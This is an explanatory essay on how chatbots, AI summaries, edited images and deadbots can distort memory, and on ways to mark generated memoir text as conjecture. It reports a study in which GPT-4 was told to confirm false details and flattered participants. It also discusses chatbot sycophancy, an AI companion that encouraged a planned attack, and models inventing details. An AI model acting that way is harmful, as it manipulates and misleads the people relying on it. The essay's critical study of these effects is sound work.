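Most additions to a memoir are also much smaller than the events in implantation studies. Andrews and Brewin agree with their critics Lindsay and Ira Hyman, whom they quote, that researchers can produce false reports of trivial details more easily than false reports of important experiences. An invented car crash would probably startle the person who was supposed to have been in it, but the same person could easily believe an invented detail about a coat pocket, which is also the kind of detail that families repeat.

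## Studies of people's memories after using AI

In the older experiments, the false details came from relatives' stories, doctored photographs and human interviewers. Since 2024, researchers have repeated some of them with chatbots, generated summaries and AI-edited pictures. They mostly test what people remember of a video, an article or a set of pictures, because they can then check every answer. Interviews with people who talk to simulations of dead relatives are much closer to studies of family memory, but the interviewers have no record to check the answers against.

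### A chatbot with instructions to mislead

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery. They played Pac-Man for a few minutes and were then split into four groups of 50. The control group went straight to the memory test. A second group first answered 25 yes-or-no questions in an online survey, and five of the questions contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The fourth got them from a chatbot based on GPT-4, which also commented on each answer.

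The researchers told GPT-4 to confirm the false details. When one participant agreed that there had been a camera by the car, the chatbot praised the answer and added that the camera had probably filmed the car and perhaps the robbers' faces. Another participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that a tattoo might have been hard to notice. The participant later reported having seen one.

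People answered the questions in the memory test, such as whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"). Any answer above 4 to a question about a false detail counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 people took the same test again.

| Group | False details accepted at once | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
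| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is a share of answers, not of the people who used the chatbot. Those people accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details.

The scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more than the survey did, which suggests that a chat window makes little difference by itself. GPT-4's comments probably caused most of the extra errors (the two chatbots differed at p = 0.04). Those comments combined confirmation, praise, repetition and new details, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. In the forced confabulation studies, confirmation from a human interviewer had a similar effect.

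The GPT-4 group's rate barely changed over the week, and Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be unusually stable. But the control group's rate nearly doubled in the same week, so the GPT-4 group's rate went from more than three times the control group's to 1.8 times. The first memory test may explain the control group's rise, because it asked everyone about the tattoo and the other false details, and a week is long enough for people to forget where they heard about them.

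The paper also reports that confidence in false memories was about twice as high after the GPT-4 chatbot as in the control group, but a group with more false memories would score higher on this measure even if its members were no more confident in each one. The researchers measured confidence as the distance above the midpoint of the scale, so every false memory scores at least 1. The control group averaged 0.475, so its average must include zeros from people who had no false memories.

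No memoir company would give its chatbot these instructions, but ordinary chatbots may behave similarly without them because of *sycophancy*, their tendency to agree with users. The experiment shows that this kind of agreement can alter a memory that is only minutes old, though it doesn't measure how often chatbots do this unprompted.

### Pictures that changed between viewings

Much of the same team tested pictures next, in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 200 people swiped through 24 images, spending about five seconds on each, then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set labelled "AI-enhanced image". Depending on the group, this set contained the original pictures, the same pictures with 12 of the 24 altered using Photoshop's AI tools, five-second AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from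 the altered versions. Participants then answered questions about the originals, such as whether the bride had been smiling.

People who had seen the unaltered pictures twice gave false answers to 18.9% of the 12 critical questions. The rate was 31.4% for people who had seen altered pictures and 38.7% for those who had seen videos made from altered pictures, slightly more than double the first group's rate. For videos made from unaltered pictures it was 23.7%, an increase that could have been chance. Confidence in the false answers rose less, by 10% with altered pictures and 19% with videos made from them. Changes to people, such as a different expression or ethnicity, produced the most false answers.

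Participants glanced at one set of strangers' pictures and then had to distinguish it in memory from a second, nearly identical set. Someone who lived with her grandmother for years has far more memories to compare with one picture altered to add a smile. But a descendant who never met the woman in an altered portrait has less to go on than the participants, who at least saw the original pictures.

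People are already making videos of this kind from their own photographs. Pillay's *'The Dead Have Never Been This Talkative'* describes how Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, animated a picture of himself as a child in his late mother's arms. We can't predict from the experiment how such a clip affects a decades-old memory, because it tested people within minutes and used no pictures from their own lives.

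### Reading a wrong account

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports the team's third experiment, in which 180 people each read one article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. They then read an AI summary of the article, discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, or did neither. Half of the summaries and half of the chatbots mixed false points with the true ones.

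People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. They were also the least confident in their memories, so a misleading conversation doesn't always leave people surer of themselves. According to the abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

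That result matters for memoirs because most relatives will read the finished text without talking to the chatbot. A larger experiment by a different team found that reading alone had a strong effect. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the study, which Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno released in September 2026. It closely follows the stop-sign experiment from the 1970s. People watched a 25-second animation of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a summary and took a test with two choices per question.

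Of the 328 people whose answers counted, those whose summary matched the video chose the right sign 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those whose summary named the wrong sign. Nearly everyone (96.6%) still knew whether the scene had taken place by day or at night.

Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) presents this as evidence that such summaries can rewrite memory. But some participants may have paid no attention to the sign and used the summary as their best source. If so, the correct summary helped one group as much as the wrong one hurt the other, and part of the 39-point gap comes from that help. SmarterArticles calls 44.8% worse than a coin toss, but if the groups were roughly equal in size, the difference from 50% would be small enough to be due to chance. Which explanation is right may not matter much to a family, because people also pass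 on false details that they believe but have no memory of.

The researchers, not the models, put the wrong signs in the summaries. In a separate part of the study, they asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 factual summaries of the animations. Twelve of these added things that were not in the video, such as extra pedestrians and vehicles, and 19 left out the collision. So models add false details to accounts of an event, and people absorb false details from such accounts, but nobody has yet tested how the models' unedited errors affect people's memories.

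Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, where the first three experiments took place, conclude that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity" to distort memory. The results don't support the word "unprecedented", because none of the experiments compared a chatbot with a person who gave the same false information in the same way. But the method clearly takes less work with AI. The mall researchers had to interview relatives and write each false story by hand, whereas a chatbot can produce a personal one in seconds.

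### Forgetting who thought of it

A person can discount a chatbot's suggestion that it rained on the day he emigrated only as long as he remembers that the detail came from the chatbot. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well people remember such sources after a week.

Researchers asked 184 people to come up with 40 ideas for solving everyday problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and to write a sentence about each. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, participants had to paste in text from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had worded the sentence alone or with AI.

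| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Recalled the idea's source correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |

Since there were only two possible answers, every error in the last row was a person claiming the chatbot's idea as their own, which happened about 62% of the time. These figures suggest that a man who rewrites a chatbot's suggestions for his memoir in his own words is the most likely to forget that they weren't his, even though he may feel that rewriting them gives him control of the memoir.

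One explanation, based on source monitoring, is that people could mistake their memory of the effort of writing a sentence for a memory of the effort of having the idea. Another is that the test showed participants the sentence but not the original idea, so they may have recognised the sentence's style and assumed that the idea came from the same source. They would then do well when both had the same source and poorly when they didn't. People reading an old memoir chapter are in the same position because they see only the finished sentences.

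Participants also claimed to remember unseen sentences that Zindulka and colleagues had written. When one of these was about a problem they had worked on, they said they remembered it 39% of the time. This happened even though the sentences had distinctive invented names, such as AquaClean for a genetically modified kelp. Two-thirds of the sentences in the test were genuine, so some people were probably just inclined to say yes. Participants also overestimated how well they had done, particularly at identifying the source of the ideas.

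These were practical suggestions on topics the researchers chose, and few people care who first thought of an eco-friendly material. Someone would probably remember for longer that a claim about his mother came from a chatbot and not from her. He can also compare the claim with what he knows of her. But he may have nothing to compare with details such as the weather, a coat pocket or a gesture on a quay, and then his only protection is remembering that they came from the chatbot.

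### The scarf

A *deadbot* is a chatbot set up to speak as a particular person who has died. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used one for at least a month. Twenty were simulating a parent or grandparent. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, and gave it stories, timelines and favourite phrases. Some also used recordings to reproduce the dead person's voice.

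One participant, a 29-year-old woman, showed an old photograph to a bot simulating her grandmother. The bot replied that it had been very windy that day, and that her grandmother had told her to put on her scarf, but she had refused and wound it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this and wondered whether the bot had invented it. "Does this memory actually exist and I just forgot," she wondered.

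The scarf is the same kind of detail as Rosa's orange peel. The photograph and the grandmother were real, but the bot added weather, a gesture and dialogue that no photograph could have recorded. An older relative who was there that day might be able to confirm or correct these details, but the granddaughter could not do so from her own memory.

Li and Lan use this exchange to illustrate how generated and authentic memories blur, but it shows doubt rather than a false memory. She said she didn't seem to remember the scene, and she hadn't accepted that it happened, so her answer would not have counted as a false memory under the coding scheme for the mall and balloon experiments. A single interview can't show what she might say about the scarf in five years.

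Interviews are also bad at finding the most important cases, in which people fully accept a false memory. Pataranutaporn says in *AI doesn't just lie* that people seldom question their own memory. The scarf is in the study because the woman did question hers. If she had fully accepted it, she would have described a windy day with her grandmother, and the interviewers would have had no reason to ask where the memory came from.

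For the same reason, the study can't establish the sequence it proposes, in which real memories first grow stronger, then become idealised and finally mix with invented ones. Each person gave one interview, and nobody had recorded what they remembered before they started. The interviewers also asked whether the AI had "subtly influenced" their memories, which could lead people to report a change they may not be able to detect.

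The interviews are more convincing about how people use deadbots. Users actively questioned or interpreted what the bot said. A 40-year-old woman corrected her simulated father, telling him, "you never used to talk to me this way." Others interrupted conversations that felt wrong. A man whose simulated uncle forgot things decided that this was normal at his uncle's age, and so treated a technical fault as evidence that the imitation was good.

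Many of the mourners found comfort in talking to their deadbots. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said talking to the simulation felt like being forgiven, although she knew it wasn't real. Another compared her deadbot to a crutch. Friends had told some of the mourners to move on, but they could talk to the bot about their loss at any hour, as often as they wanted.

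Several participants also made the dead seem better than they had been. The woman who had corrected her father's manner said that she would gradually forget how stern and stubborn he had been, because she didn't want him to become like that. Another participant deliberately didn't tell the bot family secrets. A deadbot that has been given only good stories will keep repeating them, which tends to strengthen people's memory of those stories.

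People idealise the dead even without technology. Pillay quotes somebody whose grandfather yelled at his wife all the time but became "the most wonderful man in the world" once he had died. To find out whether deadbots add to this, researchers would have to compare people who use them with similar mourners who don't. They would also need to account for the possibility that people who seek out a deadbot may already have been more inclined to idealise the dead.

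### Ward on the single voice

Two philosophers have tried to explain what might be going wrong in cases like these. Helena Ward of Oxford published "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion" in November 2026, and SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out the argument in detail. Ward uses *mnemonic distortion* to mean a harm in which a simulation's false portrayals of a dead person become part of how we remember that person. This can happen without a false memory of any particular event. For example, a daughter may wrongly come to think of her father as gentle because his simulation was gentle.

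Ward traces the risk to what she calls *boundary conflation*. Some of a deadbot's statements repeat what the person wrote, some extend it, and some have no basis, but all appear in the same window, in the same style and under the same name. A simulated Rosa might mention the shoes and the orange, then add that her mother Assunta wept on the quay. A reader couldn't tell from her words that the detail about Assunta had a different origin.

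She compares this to reading a biography of an author one already knows well. The familiar parts are right, so the reader trusts the unfamiliar parts too, and some of those are invented.

The comparison is good, but a deadbot user is in a worse position than the reader of an ordinary biography. The familiar parts of a biography are evidence about the rest, because a writer who got them right probably did some research. Under a simple rule for estimating reliability that goes back to Laplace, someone who checks ten claims and finds them all correct should expect the next one to be correct with a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. But if the user told the bot those ten things herself, its correct answers show only that it can use what she gave it, and they are no evidence about Assunta.

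Ward adds that people tend to overrate the accuracy of language models, that they think a source is more capable if it responds to them, and that grief can impair judgment. She also rejects the defence that mourners want only closeness, because a generative system produces new claims about the dead whatever the user wants from it. Someone who asks a simulation of their father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought. A photograph adds no new claims unless someone has edited or animated it.

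Older memory research, such as the experiment with the Slime and the real class photograph, supports the central step. The newer experiments don't test it, because none varied how much true personal detail surrounded the false detail.

The interviews partly support Ward. Users quickly noticed a wrong tone or a mistake about something they knew, which often reminded them that they were talking to a machine. The scarf was harder to judge because it contradicted nothing. If this pattern is general, people will catch errors that clash with their memories but miss those that fill a gap. A more accurate deadbot would then make fewer of the mistakes that make users suspicious, and its remaining inventions would be more persuasive.

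Ward concedes that people reconstruct their memories even without AI. A daughter's memories of her late father may also shift when she pictures what he would have said, or when her brother tells the same story differently. Ward also concedes that the risk is "contingent on design", so not every deadbot has to cause it. Researchers could test the theory by varying the design. They could give mourners the same invented detail either in the dead person's voice or in a plain note about that person, surround it with few or many true details, and ask about it some weeks later. If Ward is right, more people should accept the invented detail when it comes in the dead person's voice, and when more true details surround it. Planting false memories of dead relatives would be hard to justify ethically, so researchers might have to use trivial details and tell participants the truth afterwards.

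### Osler on errors made together

While Ward's deadbot misleads its user, Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, is more interested in errors that a person and a chatbot produce together. According to ScienceBlog's *When Chatbots Join the Delusion*, Osler starts from the theory of *distributed cognition*, which holds that thinking can extend beyond one person's head. When a long-married couple reconstructs a holiday, for example, each may supply details the other has forgotten. Osler thinks that chatbots now play a similar part for many people, and that either the person or the chatbot can introduce errors.

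An AI can introduce an error into a process of remembering that otherwise works. Osler imagines a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a chatbot to recall his favourite places in New York. If the chatbot adds a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that doesn't exist, he may come to remember visiting it, especially if it also generates a photograph of him there.

The error can also begin with the user, and the chatbot then builds on it. Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had discussed the plan with his AI companion for weeks, and it had encouraged him. Chail was later assessed as psychotic, and his delusions were more about his identity and mission than about his past, so his case is weak evidence about ordinary remembering. Osler also considers milder cases, such as someone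 whose chatbot helps them polish a self-serving account of a break-up.

On this view, a chatbot differs from a notebook because it can provide social validation. People check their experiences against other people's, and a chatbot that agrees with a mistaken belief can make it feel shared.

Chan and colleagues came closest to measuring this. Their two chatbots asked the same misleading questions, but only one responded to the answers, and its users accepted about ten percentage points more of the false details in the first test. That fits Osler's account, but the responses also repeated and extended the false details, which might have influenced users even without any sense of agreement. The researchers introduced the errors in that experiment, and none of these studies started with a participant's own mistake and measured whether a chatbot made it grow.

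The finding that people lose track of who contributed what is also consistent with this. Once a user can't tell his ideas from the chatbot's, he can't give the chatbot's less weight, and it makes some sense to call the result a joint product.

ScienceBlog reports that Osler expects better engineering to help only partly. Developers can make models less likely to agree with users, but a chatbot that challenged every claim would be unusable, and chatbots have little besides the user's own account for judging which claims to challenge.

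The woman who corrected her simulated father may be an example of this. Li and Lan present corrections like hers as part of how users shape a deadbot, but such corrections don't necessarily make it more accurate. She also wanted to forget how stern her father had been, so when she told the bot that he had never talked to her that way, she may have been right, or she may have been removing a true trait that the bot had reproduced by accident. The bot had no way to check, but a brother who grew up in the same house could have told her that their father talked like that all the time.

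## Ways to mark a completion as conjecture

The prose of a generated memoir doesn't show which details came from the family and which came from the model. Editors of damaged texts, genealogists and memoir writers faced a similar problem long before chatbots and developed several kinds of *conjecture mark*, meaning any sign that a detail is a guess. Some researchers now build such marks into the software that writes the text.

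### A letter with a torn corner

Suppose Rosa's granddaughter finds a letter that Rosa wrote to a friend called Nina shortly before she sailed. The top right corner is missing. In English, with slashes for the torn part, the letter reads:

```
Naples, Sunday 9 March 194//////////
Dear Nina, the ship leaves on //////
My brother will carry my trunk to the ///
and has promised not to cry.
Rosa
```

The tear removed the last digit of the year and the ends of two more lines. The brother's name is missing because Rosa never wrote it.

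The granddaughter has other evidence. In the 1940s, 9 March fell on a Sunday only in 1941 and 1947. Italy was at war in March 1941, when few civilians could emigrate by sea, so 1947 is the better guess if Rosa got the weekday right. A baptism register lists two brothers, Carlo and Pietro. Rosa's niece has heard that Pietro had already left for Argentina, which points to Carlo.

A model with all this material might write that Carlo wept as he carried the trunk through the crowd in March 1947. The calendar supports the year and a family story supports the name, but nothing supports the tears or the crowd.

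### Brackets for lost text

Scholars who publish inscriptions and papyri mostly follow the Leiden conventions, which date from 1931. As IRT2009's *Epigraphic Conventions* sets out, square brackets enclose text that damage destroyed and the editor restored. If the editor can't restore it, the brackets contain an estimate of how many characters are missing, or a question mark if nobody can tell. An editor might print Rosa's letter like this:

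```
Naples, Sunday 9 March 194[7?]
Dear Nina, the ship leaves on [ .. ? .. ]
My brother will carry my trunk to the [harbour?]
and has promised not to cry.
Rosa
```

The second line stays open because either a weekday or a date would fit. "Harbour" is tentative because "quay" would fit too.

Many editors now type such texts with tags from the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI), a standard for digital editions, and software converts the tags into brackets. The tag for restored text is "supplied". Tupman and Bodard (2026), in *Editorial restoration*, require it to state a reason, such as "lost", and allow restorations based on other texts or on what the editor knows of the context. For tentative restorations, Tupman (2026), in a companion page of *Editorial restoration*, adds a certainty value, which the software prints as a question mark inside the bracket. The year in Rosa's letter becomes:

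`194<supplied reason="lost" cert="low">7</supplied>`

UNF DHI's *Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions* grades restorations more finely, with low, medium or high certainty. An editor can also restore part of a gap and leave the rest open. EpiDoc, a set of TEI guidelines for ancient documents, shows how to tag the two parts separately but print them in one pair of brackets. That would suit the third line if the tear might have removed a time of day as well as the harbour.

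The system shows exactly where the guess begins and ends, but it doesn't explain why the editor chose 7, so the reader needs a note about the calendar. It also has no suitable mark for Carlo's name. Printing "my brother [Carlo]" would wrongly suggest that Rosa wrote a name and the tear removed it. Angle brackets would be wrong too, because they mark letters that a stonecutter left out by mistake. TEI has a separate "certainty" tag, but according to an older version of the TEI guidelines, it isn't meant for confidence in a factual claim. The brother's name belongs in a commentary on the letter, where genealogists have their own marks.

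### Graded words and numbered grades

Elizabeth Shown Mills, who wrote the standard American guide to citing genealogical sources, ranks six qualifying words. She defined them in a comment on Anglo-Celtic Connections' *Perceptions of Probability in Genealogy* (2018), after the blogger had put them in the wrong order.

| Word | What the writer means by it | A claim about the letter |
|---|---|---|
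| Certainly | No reasonable doubt, after sound research | Rosa had a brother |
| Probably | More likely than not, after sound research | She wrote in 1947 |
| Likely | Some evidence, but far from proved | The brother was Carlo |
| Possibly | The odds are at least slightly in favour | The ship left within a week |
| Apparently | An untested impression from common experience | Rosa was leaving for good |
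| Perhaps | A plausible idea that nobody has tested | Nina came to the harbour |

A cautionary word needs a reason beside it. Evidence Explained's *Using Wiggle Words (Qualifiers)* (2014), on Mills's own website, calls such a word without an explanation "a cop-out". The granddaughter should write that the brother was likely Carlo, because the register names two brothers and the niece had heard that Pietro was abroad. A reader who later finds Pietro on a Naples payroll for 1947 will then know which part of the argument was wrong.

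Readers also don't share Mills's scale. In Genea-Musings' *Words We Use* (2008), one genealogist assigned percentages to the same six words, including 80% for "likely", 65% for "probably", 50% for "possibly", 35% for "perhaps" and 20% for "apparently". To that reader, the brother's name would seem more certain than the year, the reverse of what the granddaughter meant. In the informal poll that started the 2018 discussion, 46 Reddit users ranked "probable" above "likely" but "probably" below it.

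Even people who adopt the scale find it hard to apply. In *Levels of confidence*, cryptoref (2020), a user of Mills's site, found the middle words too close in meaning and asked how clients would know the ranking without a key. The site agreed in its reply that few reports print a key.

Family-tree programs exchange data in a format called GEDCOM, which lets a user grade evidence from 0 to 3. A grade of 3 means direct and primary evidence, 2 means official records made some time after the event, 1 means questionable sources such as interviews and oral genealogies, and 0 means unreliable evidence or estimates.

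These grades fit the letter poorly. The niece's story about Pietro gets a 1, while the year 1947 gets a 0 because it is an estimate, even though the calendar is better evidence than the story. The standard does warn that the grades have no numeric meaning, and describes its own structures for recording confidence as inadequate and likely to change.

Grades are even less useful against invention, because GEDCOM allows them only on source citations. A name that a model made up has no citation and therefore no grade, so it looks like any other fact whose source someone forgot to enter. If the granddaughter later cites her generated family history as the source for the name, she can even grade the citation 1, since the examples for that grade include autobiographies.

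*An AI Genealogical Source Reliability Scale and Conflict Audit Framework* (Genealogy's Star, 2025) proposes a scale specifically for information from AI. Grade 1 is a transcription that a person has compared word for word with the original image, finding no discrepancies. Grade 5, "Suspected Fiction", is a claim that contradicts the records or has no citation anyone can check, and the framework advises keeping it out of the tree. The scale is more useful than a general warning about AI because it separates a checked transcription of Rosa's letter from a made-up brother. Its weak point is grade 2, which relies partly on the AI's own confidence score being above 95%.

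### "Perhaps" in a memoir

A memoir full of brackets and grades would be tiresome to read, so memoirists mark conjecture in the wording of the sentence. In Brevity's *Perhapsing*, the essayist Lisa Knopp names this technique after its most common cue, the word "perhaps". Her main example is Maxine Hong Kingston's essay about an aunt in China who became pregnant while her husband was away, then killed herself and the baby. Kingston had only her mother's brief account, so she speculated that perhaps the aunt met the man in the fields, or perhaps he noticed her in the marketplace. But she stated without a "perhaps" that he was not a stranger, because the village had no strangers.

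Knopp argues that admitting uncertainty makes a narrator more trustworthy. In an essay about some red shoes she had wanted as a child, Susan Griffin admits that she can't remember whether her grandmother bought them, and she interrupts her description of a sweater to ask whether she is embellishing. Knopp says these admissions lead her to trust Griffin's other memories.

Applied to the letter, perhapsing might produce this:

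> Rosa's brother had promised not to cry. Perhaps he kept the promise until the trunk was on board. He may have waited at the harbour until the ship was out of sight.

Only the first sentence comes from the letter, and the others say openly that they are guesses.

A cue such as "perhaps" doesn't always cover every sentence that needs it. Knopp writes that Kingston needn't repeat the word each time, because readers can see that one speculation leads to another. But the passage Knopp quotes includes the sentence "She obeyed him; she always did as she was told." If someone copies that sentence alone into a family tree, it becomes a statement of fact about the aunt.

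Other writers object to the guessing itself. AWP's *What If* quotes Phillip Lopate, who argues that inventing isn't difficult and that finding the pattern in actual experience is harder. He also warns that readers stop following the story and start wondering how the author knew. On Rosa's page, it would help if readers stopped to wonder that.

Writers may also be tempted to go beyond "perhaps" and invent dialogue. One writer in CRAFT (2026) defends inventing dialogue for a woman who had always advised her never to be scared, on the grounds that it "carries truth". The dialogue may well be true to the woman's character, but nobody heard her say it, and the same defence would excuse a model's invented saying in an obituary.

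In Brevity's *Beyond Perhapsing*, Gwendolyn Edward prefers to signal imagination by changing the narrator's voice. She describes a memoir by Elissa Washuta that includes a letter from her psychiatrist. The letter begins in clinical language, but then the psychiatrist admits that Washuta was her favourite patient. An alert reader can tell from the shift that Washuta is now writing in the psychiatrist's place. This works well in literary memoir, but a family history needs a mark that an inattentive reader will also notice.

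### Writing about people whom archives left out

Saidiya Hartman's "critical fabulation" goes further than perhapsing, and she is unusually open about its dangers. In *Venus in Two Acts*, she returns to two girls who died aboard the slave ship Recovery. In 1792 a jury acquitted the ship's captain, John Kimber, of murdering them. The trial recorded nothing about one of the girls except that the crew called her Venus and that she was ill.

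Hartman imagines the girls as friends, one holding the other as she dies. She writes the scene in conditionals ("if I could have"), then explains why she had left it out of an earlier book. She feared what she might invent, and came to think that she had wanted to console herself with the scene. Her method requires "narrative restraint", a refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure. She also retells events in divergent versions, so that no single account is treated as definitive.

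The case for writing this way is that the surviving records come from captains, surgeons and lawyers, so a historian who repeats only those records repeats the view those writers had of the girls. Sarah Haley, in AAIHS's *Intimate Historical Practice*, adds that Hartman starts from the certainty that each of these people had a life beyond the document. Haley also describes the research behind Hartman's later book, including stacks of papers across several rooms and long passages that Hartman could recall word for word.

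The historian Suzannah Lipscomb gives the main objection in History Today's *Make Believe*, which is that historians do not make things up. But she defends Hartman, because Hartman marks the limits of what anyone can know and grounds her work in the archive. Lipscomb adds that archives contain fictions too, such as the official files that labelled young Black women "wayward" for walking home late from work.

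Even when an account is hedged, readers may feel more certain than its author. Rijks (2024), in *Narrativism, critical fabulation, and the ethics of history writing*, praises Tiya Miles's book about an enslaved woman called Rose. When Miles began, the only known trace of Rose was some embroidery on a cotton sack. Miles filled her account with "probably", "maybe" and "perhaps", yet Rijks writes that by the end of the chapter "we feel as if we know Rose". Rijks means this as a compliment, but it also suggests that a carefully hedged account can leave a vivid impression of a life.

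There is much less reason to speculate about Rosa's letter, because nobody silenced her and the corner probably just tore. Hartman's restraint is the more useful part of the method here. A writer who followed it would leave the brother unnamed in the story and let the reader see that Rosa hadn't needed to name him to Nina.

### Asking a question or leaving a blank

All these practices work only if the writer knows which words are guesses. An editor who restores the missing 7 in 1947 remembers doing it, but a language model produces the 7 in the same way as the 194. A system for families therefore has to keep track of which parts are guesses.

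The simplest design is to ask the family before writing. The program lists what the requested page needs, compares the list with the family's material, and turns each missing item into a question, as StorySage does for its next interview. For the letter, the question might be, "Do you know which brother this was? We can leave the name out." The offer to leave the name out matters because people can come to remember answers that an interviewer made them invent. "Did Carlo cry?" would be a worse question because it includes an unproved name and suggests that he cried. Sometimes, though, the family wanted help because nobody is left to ask.

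When nobody can answer, the program can leave a visible blank, such as "her brother (name not recorded)". Polmanarkivet, a self-funded archive of the Polman, Påhlman and von Pohlmann families, follows a strict version of this practice. It uses AI to transcribe and translate old documents but never to fill in missing, faded or damaged words. AI may help estimate a date from other evidence, which the archive publishes as an estimate, but may not establish who was related to whom. Under these rules, a model could help estimate the year 1947 but couldn't supply the name Carlo.

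Polmanarkivet also lets AI draft articles, with prompts that forbid invented facts and imagined detail, and a person then checks every claim against its source. That check is essential, because GPT-5.4 still added unsupported details to Renze's life when told not to. A program could enforce part of the rule if someone outlined the torn area on a scan of the letter, by rejecting any transcription that supplies words for that area. No such check exists for the brother's name, because no damage to the paper marks where it is missing.

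### Tying each sentence to a source

Another approach is to make the model show where each sentence came from. Many AI search tools already attach citations, but *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2023 audit in which the citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences.

*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a stricter system for summarising several documents. Every sentence must carry an identifier that links to a specific passage in a source, and the program deletes any sentence whose identifier doesn't work. It would delete a sentence about the crowd at the harbour unless the model had linked it to some line of the letter. But a working link doesn't guarantee that the linked passage supports the sentence. The paper lists five ways it can fail to do so, and each could happen with Rosa's papers.

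| Failure | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| The claim misreads its passage | "Her brother wept", linked to the line in which he promises not to |
| The system restores a wrong name, time or place | "Pietro will carry my trunk", linked to "my brother" |
| The link leads to another occurrence of the same words | A link to "my brother" in a different letter |
| The system merges two claims that differ | The niece's "someone saw her off", merged with "will carry my trunk" |
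| The automatic check of support is wrong | The checker accepts "1947" as Rosa's own words |

The second failure is the most dangerous in family history. Replacing "my brother" with a name makes a sentence clearer on its own, so a good summariser has a reason to do it.

A model can also attach a correct detail to the wrong record. *Beyond fabrication* is about AI research agents that report real numbers but link them to the wrong results. Its archive holds thousands of entries, many with the same value for different quantities, so the hard part is establishing which entry a claim refers to. A parish register with three boys called Carlo Ferrante poses the same problem.

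Linking whole sentences to sources is often too coarse. "In March 1947 Carlo carried her trunk" has at least three parts that need separate support. *PaperTrail* (2026) splits both answers and sources into individual claims, matches them, and shows what is missing. *LAQuer* (2025) lets the reader select any words and ask where they came from. The granddaughter could highlight "Carlo" and find that the name came from the register, not the letter. But she would have to suspect the name first, and people rarely suspect a detail that fits the rest of the story.

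### Separating known, inferred and imagined text

Even a correct link doesn't show how the writer used the source. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to identify, for each sentence it writes, the source document, the supporting sentence in that document, and whether the new sentence is a quotation, a compression (summary) or an inference.

The training rewards the model for text that resembles an expert-checked answer and for matching that answer's source labels. The score for labels combines *precision*, the share of the model's labels that are correct, with *recall*, the share of the correct labels that it found:

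> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the sentence is "In March 1947 Rosa expected her brother to carry her trunk." The correct labels are inference from the first line and compression of the third. If the model labels the first a quotation instead of an inference, only one of its two labels matches the two correct ones, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The model loses credit for presenting an inferred year as Rosa's own words, even though it cited the right line.

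Wei and colleagues trained a model based on the small open model Qwen3-8B. It beat 14 others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a combined score for answers and sources. But models were still much better at labelling quotations than inferences. This is a serious weakness for family history, because relatives can easily check quotations and the doubt lies in the inferences.

Labels can also be correctly formatted but wrong. Vicuna-7B, an old and small model, formatted its labels correctly 92.4% of the time, but its F1 score for their content was only 6.7 out of 100. Newer models do better, but readers still can't tell from the formatting whether a label is accurate.

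Wei and colleagues' scheme has no label for imagined text. Its three relations, quotation, compression and inference, come from an earlier scheme that also had an "other" category, which Wei and colleagues dropped because it was rare and vague. That is reasonable for answers drawn from documents. In a memoir, though, imagined text would be the most important category, and a model limited to these three labels will probably call Carlo's tears an inference.

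A memoir tool could instead treat every sentence as imagined until it passes a test:

| Label | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A source contains the claim | Rosa wrote that her brother would carry the trunk |
| Inferred | The program can show the sources and the reasoning | She wrote in 1947 |
| Imagined | Everything else | He wept at the harbour |

"He carried her trunk" is only an inference, because Rosa wrote the letter before she left and her brother may not have carried it after all. Ordinary code can check an exact quotation, but someone has to judge whether an inference is sound. If the model that wrote the sentence also judges it, it may label its own guess as known.

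### Several versions and a family ruling

A single completion looks like the answer even when it is marked as conjecture. A tool could instead generate several, compare them, and show the family where they differ. For the departure, it might offer one version in which Carlo carries the trunk, one in which Pietro is still in Naples, and one in which the brother never arrives. Each version should come with the record that would support it or rule it out, such as a passenger list showing when Pietro sailed. Hartman's divergent retellings serve a similar purpose.

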